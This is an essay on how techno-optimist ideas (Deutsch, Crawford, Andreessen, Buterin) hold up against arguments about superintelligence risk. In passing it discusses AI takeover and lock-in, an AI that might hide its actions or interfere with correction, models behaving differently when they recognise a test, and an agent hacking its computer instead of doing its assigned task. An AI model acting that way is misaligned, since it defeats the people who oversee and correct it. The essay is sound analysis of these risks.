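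Crawford argues that humans inherited a dangerous world and that safety, like wealth, is an achievement of science and institutions, in reply to people who favour technology and see safety as an enemy. Testing delays a new drug, but people want drugs for their health, so a safe drug next year may be greater progress than an untested one now. Speed is therefore the wrong measure of progress. Crawford admits that people must still decide how much speed to give up for how much safety, but solutionism includes no rule for deciding.

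He has applied the approach to AI since 2023. In The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks*, he expected both the benefits and the risks to be extraordinary. All software has bugs, and he thought AI was certain to have them because developers train it instead of designing it and so understand it poorly. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* added that AI could cause disasters without developing any goals of its own, because simple bugs would be enough once it controlled aircraft, power plants and financial markets.

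Crawford urged supporters of technology to look for these risks themselves and propose ways to deal with them. Part of his reasoning was political. He argued that the public was already worried, and that if nobody offered a plan that let development continue, some other plan would win. He feared a regulator that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, and compared this to nuclear power, where he thought such demands had stalled progress for decades. He preferred the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies were introducing cautiously and in stages.

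In February 2026 Crawford commented on Anthropic research suggesting that powerful AI might fail incoherently, more like an industrial accident than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated such accidents but doubted that the finding would hold as AI improved. He wrote that more coherent AI would be better able to pursue a wrong goal, so classic misalignment was no less worrying than before.

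In the same digest he quoted Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI and warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to measure them. This is a serious difficulty for solutionism, because people who cannot measure a problem will find it hard to know whether they have solved it. Painter also asked whether society should wait to act until someone shows that a danger is real, if nobody can rule it out.

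### Two rules for the burden of proof

The precautionary and proactionary principles imply opposite answers to Painter's question. The precautionary principle appears to have come from a German concept, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and has no single wording. More's *The Proactionary Principle* quotes two influential versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and explicitly puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

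More reverses the Wingspread rule, so that people are free to innovate unless someone justifies a restriction. In *The Proactionary Principle* he allows restrictions only where the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. He says they should be proportionate to the likely harm, and that decision makers should set a time to revisit them. He also wants a full account of what people lose by giving up a technology.

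Max More objects that supporters of the precautionary principle imagine the worst outcome of acting and assume that not acting is harmless. He says they overlook natural dangers such as infection and famine, and the damage that lower living standards do to health. They also deprive people of what they could learn by trying things. He thinks a society that had applied the principle widely would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

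The difference between the rules matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests cannot settle whether a new AI system would help terrorists make a deadly virus. Under the Wingspread rule, the developer must hold the system back until there is better evidence. Under More's rule, the developer may release it, and anyone who wants to prevent the release must show that the danger is significant.

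Both rules also need a standard of proof. If the standard is certainty, the Wingspread rule forbids almost everything, because nobody can prove that an invention will never do harm. More's rule would forbid almost nothing, since nobody can prove in advance that a catastrophe will happen. Deutsch criticizes an equally extreme version of precaution. His criticism is much weaker against the Rio wording, which a solutionist could accept.

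The choice of rule also affects who bears the risk. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, discuss fossil fuels, where companies gain from acting early without bearing all the harm from contamination. People who worry about their water supply may gain more from waiting until the harms are clearer. Much the same could be true of AI if a company collects most of the profit and everyone shares the danger.

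More's priority for irreversible harms gives limited guidance on superintelligence because he also ranks immediate threats above distant ones, and proven or more certain threats above hypothetical or less certain ones. In 2005, human extinction through AI was irreversible but also distant and hypothetical, so his criteria conflicted. The danger now looks less distant, but people still disagree about whether its probability is significant, and More's rule requires those who want restrictions to show that it is.

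The philosopher Rupert Read defends precaution where the possible loss is ruin. The University of East Anglia's *are some risks just to big too take* applies his view to the financial crisis. People in finance knew about the risks of subprime lending but tolerated them, and the financial system came extremely close to ruin. Read's approach would put the burden of proof on those who want to take greater risks, such as the creators of exotic financial products, and would keep the effects of any failure local.

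It seems reasonable to use More's rule for harms that people can survive and repair, and Read's for those they cannot. The two sides would then be arguing about which kind of harm a technology might cause, which is the right question, though they disagree on the answer for AI.

### Whether the solution comes in time

The main objection to Deutsch is that a problem can have a solution that nobody finds in time. Deutsch argues that nothing in nature stops people from eventually learning how to prevent a harm if they keep looking. But they are safe only if they learn this early enough to act before the harm becomes permanent, and his principle puts no limit on how long that learning may take.

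His wording allows for this. He writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time", and that physics may forbid removing an evil within a given period with the resources available. People with a week's warning of a large asteroid might have no physically possible way to deflect it, while people with ten years' warning might have a way but fail to discover it. A civilisation that died because it built superintelligence before it understood alignment would also fit his principle, since it would have died for lack of knowledge.

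The second part of the objection is that an error can be corrected only if someone is left to correct it. Deutsch makes an exception for brain damage, since no later advance in medicine can restore the information that made up a person once it is gone. Extinction would likewise destroy everyone's knowledge, including whatever might have repaired the mistake. Lock-in could also end error correction, if a permanent government suppressed all criticism.

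A comment on *Book review the beginning of infinity* interprets Deutsch as holding that it is wrong to cut off a person's, institution's or nation's means of creating knowledge. If that interpretation is right, he has unusually strong reasons to fear extinction and lock-in. His followers can therefore accept the objection without giving up his theory of knowledge.

People who agree that AI safety is a solvable problem may still disagree about how many failed attempts it allows. If most sensible safeguards work and mistakes do limited damage, trial and error will probably be enough. But if several plausible safeguards fail for subtle reasons before one works, and any failure could be fatal, the existence of a working safeguard offers little reassurance.

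Deutsch debated the astrophysicist Martin Rees in October 2015 (*Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*). Deutsch argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. In his view, people could have the technical means to avoid a disaster and still fail to use them.

Deutsch can answer that political failure is also a lack of knowledge, namely of how to build institutions that work. He told Horgan something similar about war, which he thinks people can end. This answer is consistent with the principle, but people may still learn how to build a weapon decades before they learn how to govern it. In the same interview, Deutsch said his greatest worry was that people with evil ideologies might have weapons of mass destruction and that nobody had a plan for defending others against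 them.

### How far the replies reach

Crawford accepts that people long learned about safety from disasters, and that this method was reliable but only worked after people had died. He replies that they now look for errors much earlier. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on precautions, and AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. This fits Deutsch's account of knowledge, since people can criticise a plan without carrying it out.

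Testing in advance can catch some faults, but it may miss those that emerge only once a system is more powerful or millions of people use it. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Crawford's February 2026 digest reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had said so often that it might be being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

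Deutsch responds to calls to slow down by arguing that standing still may not be safe either. A new virus, an asteroid or some danger nobody has thought of could strike a civilisation that had halted its research. He also argues that if precaution means keeping to what has always helped, it should mean continuing to innovate.

That is a strong argument against a general or permanent halt. It is weaker against delaying one technology, because work on vaccines, asteroid detection and AI safety could continue in the meantime. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and AI would remove them completely. Delaying AI by ten years would then add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The delay would still reduce the overall risk if ten years of safety work lowered the danger from AI by more than that. More would also want to count the people who died of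 diseases that AI could have cured.

Deutsch also replies that specific precautions are useless against dangers nobody foresees. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he concludes that a civilisation needs rapid progress and as much wealth as possible. He defines wealth as the range of physical changes people can bring about. A society with more laboratories, factories and energy has more ways to respond to an unforeseen disease. The argument is most convincing for dangers that come from outside and develop slowly enough for people to respond.

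The argument is less convincing when the danger comes from the growth of knowledge. Deutsch's definition of wealth includes the ability to cause harmful changes. Nielsen thinks a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to damage it as well as to improve it, so safety has to keep pace. A rich society might be able to produce a vaccine within weeks, but that would not be enough if a few of its members could release new viruses every day. Wealth protects people only while their defences grow at least as fast as the threats, and the principle of optimism does not guarantee that they will.

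When people face a virus or an asteroid, they also have the advantage that only they can think of new explanations. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, reports Deutsch's view that AGIs would be people and that trying to shackle their thinking would be slavery. Even if he is right, people would lose this advantage against a hostile superintelligence.

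## Why risk-focused thinkers make an exception for superintelligence

Many people who fear superintelligence are unusually keen on other technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Yet in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they say they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and drug development. They also worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They write that their fear of AI generalises to "very few other things", because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build still more powerful technology. They think people could build superintelligence safely, given a lot more time.

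Nielsen also came to his fears as someone who worked in the field. He worked mostly on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book about neural networks, which he later considered taking offline.

These critics doubt that superintelligence would preserve the conditions that make optimism about other technology reasonable. With most technology, people decide what it is for, can try again when it fails, have time to respond, and are safer after each repair. The critics give a separate argument for why each condition might fail with superintelligence.

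### Goals of its own

Constructive optimism treats technology as something people use for their own ends. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would have ends of its own:

1. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed.
2. Current methods give people very little ability to choose what future such an AI would steer towards.
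3. It could steer in many directions, and most of them would be bad for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the third premise with an analogy. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Many stories could end this way, but the outcome is so specific that it will not happen unless somebody powerful aims for it. They think a future that suits humans is just as specific. For almost any goal, there are more efficient means than people, so an AI that did not care about people would have little reason to keep them.

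The best reply is that many people are trying to produce AI that is good for humans, whereas nobody is trying to produce purple whales, so a good result would not be a coincidence, however specific it is. It might not need to be very specific either, since an AI that cared about people only somewhat, or that let them switch it off, would still allow them to correct mistakes. This reply depends entirely on the second premise, which is a claim about how well present methods work and can be at least partly checked against existing AI systems.

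Sceptics also complain that the critics never describe in detail how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen gives three reasons: any route to catastrophe that a person can describe today does not need superhuman intelligence to discover, a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who worked out a detailed route would hesitate to publish it. Although these reasons explain the lack of detail, a sceptic can still fairly give the argument less weight because of it.

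Yudkowsky and Soares's case for their policy does not depend on near-certainty of extinction, though. They say a 50% chance of superintelligence killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Königs's example of a 20% chance of extinction supports the same conclusion.

### No second attempt

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, challenges the assumption that people can learn from failure. He argues that at some point an AI will exist that could kill humanity if it tried, and that if its makers have failed to align it, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. All their earlier experiments will have involved systems too weak to kill humanity, so their methods must work the first time in conditions they have never tested.

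Yudkowsky compares this to space flight. NASA spent about $1 billion on two Viking probes in the 1970s, and Viking 1 worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers knew they could not repair faults by hand, so they built in a way to change its software from Earth. In 1982 they used this feature to send new instructions for the ageing battery, but accidentally overwrote the data that pointed the antenna and never regained contact. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, probably because vapour had leaked into its fuel lines during an 11-month journey and no sensor detected it.

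Several alignment researchers had already answered earlier versions of this argument, and the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability* collects their replies. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments before the critical attempt. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Joe Carlsmith points out that people still learn from failures that are not existential.

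Yudkowsky's defenders say nobody denies that people can learn from weaker systems, and that what matters is whether they will learn enough. One of them imagines a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't help. Another participant answers that the disagreement is therefore about how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and that stories about space probes cannot settle it. That seems right. Having only one attempt also doesn't make failure likely, since both sides in a war may have only one attempt and one of them often wins.

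The discussion also defines a critical attempt as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts. By this definition, deflecting an asteroid that will arrive in ten years has a deadline, but the first attempt isn't critical, because people can send one mission, watch it fail and send another. With superintelligence, extra time alone would not provide a second attempt, but a way to detect failure before it was complete might. One participant puts much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it could turn a critical failure into one that allows another attempt.

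But knowing about a danger is not always enough. According to another participant, at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so operators had instructions in their manuals to avoid those conditions. But the figure they needed was not shown on the control panel and came from a computer in another building.

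### Speed and correction

Correction works only if it happens faster than the problem develops. A contributor to the same discussion applies this idea to Yudkowsky's examples. NASA lost its only means of correcting Viking and did not see that Mars Observer had gone wrong until it was too late. In 1940 France expected the German army to advance more slowly than it did and its own army to mobilise faster. A superintelligence might act faster than people could observe and respond, and might also hide what it was doing or interfere with their attempts to correct it.

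Society as a whole could face a similar problem if AI sped up research, including research on AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers this possibility and lists challenges that include takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls it, new weapons, and the rights of digital beings. A parliament that takes several years to pass a law on one of these might have to deal with all of them in that time.

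Deutsch denies that speed is a special danger. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a computer can think faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This may eventually be possible, but it helps only if people can speed up their brains at about the same time as the faster computer arrives. Engineers can already make programs run faster but have no comparable way to speed up a brain. Nielsen adds that brain implants and other ways of raising human intelligence might help against a rogue AI but would create new opportunities for misuse.

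A stronger reply is that intelligence is only one limit on progress. Much of science depends on observing the world, sometimes over long periods, so even a large number of AIs smarter than Einstein might achieve surprisingly little. Nielsen takes this objection seriously, but expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes industrial expansion from improvements in software. New factories and power stations take time to build and are easy to see, so governments have several ways to slow an industrial expansion. Software improvements need no new buildings, and he thinks enforceable laws against them would be hard to write. Physical bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to expect slow change in the economy than inside AI companies.

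### Repairs that postpone a worse failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, make a stranger argument, which applies to the ordinary practice of finding faults and fixing them. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The philosophers think safety measures for AI may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

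1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. With safety measures, the first failure can be expected to come when AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

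It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those precautions don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

A simple example shows how the third premise could be true. Suppose AI's capacity for harm grows by 10% a year, and the chance of a serious failure is 50% each year. The first failure will come after two years on average, and its expected damage will be about 1.2 times the damage AI could have done at the start. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 20%, the first failure will come after five years on average, with expected damage of about 1.8 times the starting level.

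An optimist can reject the first premise. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve like this indefinitely, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. If the yearly chance never fell below 1%, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be at least 63%. They also argue that causing damage doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does, just as hitting a wall is much easier than hitting a bullseye. And if AI strengthened both attack and defence, attackers who gained even a brief lead could cause a disaster.

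Others would accept that failures will happen but try to make them less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues answer that some damage is permanent and that softening failures may also delay them. But they admit that some measures could both prevent failures and soften them. In their climbing analogy, chalk only helps the climber avoid falling, while handles fixed to the rock would also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Many real safety measures resemble the handles. For example, limiting which computers an AI system can reach reduces both the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do.

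The most serious problem with the argument is that it measures only the first failure. The philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when the police can save only the village. Of course they should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be so sure of the later disasters with AI. They add that if safety measures make AI look safe, it may attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

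The difficulty remains even without that certainty. If society in the calculation above recovers after each failure and carries on, the expected total damage over ten years would be about 8.8 times the starting level without the safety measures and 3.5 times with them. By that standard, the safety measures are clearly worth having. The philosophers' conclusion is therefore most plausible if an early, smaller failure would lead people to stop or change course and a later one would leave them unable to.

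They also compare climbing with chalk only to climbing without it, and leave out the obvious option for a doomed climber, which is to get her down. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, which supports those measures much better than it supports giving up on safety. The argument is uncomfortable for a constructive optimist because it implies that a series of successful repairs could encourage people to keep increasing the power of a system they will eventually fail to control.

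### Losing the future without extinction

Superintelligence could also cause an irreversible loss even if everyone survived. In his essay, MacAskill discusses how to improve the future assuming humanity survives, and he emphasizes keeping options open. He worries that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. AI systems might be loyal to a single leader, and some might have loyalties that nobody could detect.

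Space could make a temporary advantage permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth. MacAskill argues that the first country or company to use these resources could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

His remedies mostly put off decisions that would be hard to undo. He would like governments to delay large claims on resources in space and to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

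MacAskill would also slow AI development during its fastest period. He thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want this, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their positions. Each would probably find out if the other cheated, so they could repeatedly agree to hold back as long as the other did.

Some ways of slowing down make lock-in more likely. A country far ahead of its rivals could pause without being overtaken, but it would also have more power over everyone else than any country has had before. MacAskill recognises this, and prefers a lead shared among several companies or democracies, or a single project that includes the whole world. He also warns that many of his proposals may be mistaken or even harmful.

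Most of this is compatible with constructive optimism, because the proposed remedy is to build better institutions. But the argument undermines the idea that people can always build them later. Once a regime no longer needs its citizens, they may have no way to make it accept institutions that limit its power.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the description of AI that all these arguments depend on. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a "normal" technology, but they also apply the term to electricity and the internet, so they do not mean that its effects will be small. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and deciding to adopt them. A company may release a much better model this month, but a hospital still has to find a use for it, test it and change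 how its staff work. They expect economic transformation to take decades, during which controlling AI would become a growing share of people's work.

On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures of any kind. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since its main harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

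They have since set out a version that gives more weight to AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They argue that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume superintelligence would remove every obstacle, while other people wrongly treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, enthusiasts say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and doubters reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but ask how to make them faster, perhaps by running some tests on computers.

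This applies constructive optimism to institutions. The tone has changed since 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues now say that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for AI's benefits, which mostly reach people through hospitals, firms and schools. It is weaker for the harms that worry Yudkowsky. Drug companies wait for approval because the law requires it, but an AI acting on its own goals, or a criminal using one, would not seek approval. Such an AI would still need energy, equipment and probably human help, so resilient institutions could make its task harder. How much harder would depend on how far its abilities exceeded those of the people defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this question in their 2025 essay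 by rejecting the idea of superintelligence.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

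### Deutsch on machines as people

Deutsch expects artificial general intelligence to arrive eventually but denies that it would be a new kind of threat. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) defines thinking as creating explanatory knowledge. He believes every thinking being does this as people do, by conjecture and criticism. In his view, goals are ideas too, so a thinking being can also criticise and replace its goals.

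He uses chess to show the difference. Programmers have improved chess engines by confining them ever more narrowly to lines of play that lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent another game or refuse to play. Because he regards an AGI as a person, he thinks making one would be more like raising a child than writing a program.

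One reply to the argument about goals is that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Deutsch thinks that forcing a mind into a single purpose makes it worse at solving unexpected problems. He argues that early humans had creative brains, but their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore expects a mind with a single purpose to stagnate rather than take over the planet.

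Deutsch says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that some would be criminals. To address this, he would give them full human rights and membership of an open society, whose members, in his view, have no inherent tendency to violence. He also thinks people could understand anything an AGI could, because any general-purpose computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.

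The argument is weakest where it compares AGIs with human criminals. People who can reconsider their goals may still do so badly, and intelligent people in free societies have committed terrible crimes. Society usually survives them because each has only one body and roughly the same abilities as the people trying to stop him. An AGI could run many copies of itself. Deutsch answers that the AGI would have to share its hardware with each copy, and that courts could reduce its resources by fining it. This works only while the courts are stronger than the AGI, which critics doubt.

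### The proofs of autumn 2026

Deutsch also wrote in 2019 that no computer program so far had any idea what it was doing or why. In an earlier essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he said the attempt to build AGI had made no progress at all in six decades. He also predicted that developers would have to stop setting programs testable goals and training them to reach those goals.

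Mathematics has since provided a hard test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026 and released 706 significant results at once a month later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported that two independent groups confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

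The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that solving the problem would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, Claude helped create one or the other.

Deutsch could answer that the problem came from a person. In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he began with two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Deutsch thinks choosing what to work on is the core of human thought. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would accept a future model as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it solved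 it. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard.

Deutsch could also answer that a proof is not an explanation. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, 2026). A system that tries huge numbers of steps and keeps those that pass a check resembles biological evolution, which Deutsch already recognises as a source of knowledge without understanding.

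This answer has become harder to defend as people have studied the proof. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has worked with Claude and other models on a 265-page account of the ideas behind the proof, which is still incomplete. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes both efforts. Among other things, Claude suggested how long a crucial chain of transformations should be, for a reason connected to what each link had to do. This suggestion looks a lot like a conjecture, and the checking looks like criticism. If Rubinstein and others find new concepts in the proof, it will be hard to argue that the program that produced them creates no explanatory knowledge. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell whether the proof contained a conceptual breakthrough or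 mainly used existing techniques.

The proof counts against Deutsch's claim that a mind with a fixed purpose is bad at handling unexpected difficulties. Claude worked towards a goal that software could check, and it overcame obstacles that had stopped mathematicians for 167 years. Yudkowsky concludes that similar methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that this may not extend to open-ended research, where software cannot check whether the answer is right.

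Even if Deutsch is right that Claude does not think, this is little reassurance about safety. He expects AGIs to be manageable because they would be people, who can respond to moral reasons and join an open society. A program that does not think can do neither. If such programs can still solve problems far beyond human reach, people will have to control them by some other means, and Deutsch's account of persons does not provide one.

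## Whether to speed up all technology or protective technology first

Optimists disagree about what to build first. Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, want to speed up technology as a whole. Buterin wants protective technologies to come first. Much of the dispute is about whether powerful technology is more dangerous when a few people control it or when everyone has it.

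### The case for speeding up everything

Andreessen starts from economic growth, which he thinks has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He believes a society without growth ends up fighting over what it already has.

Andreessen also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. People developed high-yield crops in response to hunger and vaccines in response to pandemics. This claim resembles Deutsch's principle of optimism, but Deutsch allows that people may not learn enough in time, a possibility Andreessen does not discuss.

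Andreessen defends letting markets choose what to build by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to society. If so, a rule that blocks a useful product mainly hurts the public. But creators also bear only a small part of the harm their technology causes. A company whose product could start an epidemic might therefore have too little reason to be careful.

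Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and calls the deaths that any slowdown would cause "a form of murder". Delay can kill people, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disagrees with Andreessen about AI, gives the example of the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. He blames six of those years on precautions by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

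In reply to Andreessen, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he would say about the lives AI could end. The first question is weaker than it looks because the same general-purpose models serve chemists, programmers and criminals, so slowing the most capable ones would slow some medical research too. The second question exposes a gap in Andreessen's argument. He counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those that speed might cause, so he cannot show which total is larger.

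Verdon, a physicist, worked on quantum computing and AI at Google before founding the computing company Extropic. He started effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale describes it as a response to the "degrowth and doomer movements". In its 2022 notes, the movement extends its physical account of life to civilisation as a whole, urges people to help civilisation grow by capturing more energy, and expresses no special loyalty to biological life.

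But a physical tendency is not worth promoting just because it exists. Epidemics also spread naturally, and people rightly try to stop them. By the standard in the notes, machines that replaced humanity and used more energy would count as progress, which most optimists would not accept.

Andreessen avoids this conclusion by insisting that technology and markets work for people. One of his reasons is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who does everything best gains by buying most things from others. He thinks this guarantees high employment however good machines become. The principle shows that people and machines could still gain from trade, but it does not guarantee people a wage they can live on.

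According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism is clearer about what it opposes than about what it supports. But Verdon does not rule out every restriction. The forum post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* paraphrases an exchange in which Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, called for better policy and institutions. Verdon agreed but thought it was far too early, and Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come.

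The post suggests one possible sign: an AI that is told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft but hacks its computer instead. Naming a sign in advance is more useful than promising to act later, as long as the sign appears while people can still respond.

### Why speed could be unsafe even with obedient AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument against speeding up technology indiscriminately in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has yet drawn a black one to luck more than to wise policy.

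Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Nobody could have ruled this out before physicists did the research. If it had been true, cities might have become impossible to live in.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. The default condition has three features:

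- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when each gains by refusing.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A black ball could be a weapon that one person can use, but it could also be a weapon that makes each great power safer if it strikes first, or a profitable product that does slight damage with each use but ruins the planet when billions of people use it. Scientists could also trigger a disaster by accident in an experiment they believed was safe.

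Nielsen calls a simple, cheap method that many individuals could use to cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". AI that sped up science might find such recipes, and an obedient system would give them to a user who asked. Nielsen therefore worries about the power a system confers even if it is aligned. A company could train its system to refuse, but that would protect people only until somebody ran an equally capable system that did not refuse.

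If ten million people could follow a recipe and only one in a million of them were malicious enough to try it each year, there would still be about ten attempts a year.

Nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist, and Bostrom does not claim to have shown that his hypothesis is true. A long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that such recipes are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in a civilisation that had discovered one would probably not be able to discuss it.

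Bostrom considers four remedies. He expects little from restricting technology in general or from changing people's motives, because either would have to work almost everywhere. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He does not recommend introducing it now and recognises that such powers could make a tyranny very hard to remove.

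In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) uses the freedom tag as an example of extreme central control, and objects that the people in control are often the source of the danger. He notes that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

### Building protective technology first

Bostrom had proposed a milder remedy in 2002, called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up those that reduce such threats. It doesn't require anyone to suppress a discovery forever. If people will one day be able to design viruses at home, for example, it matters a great deal whether good air filters and fast vaccines arrive ten years before then or ten years after.

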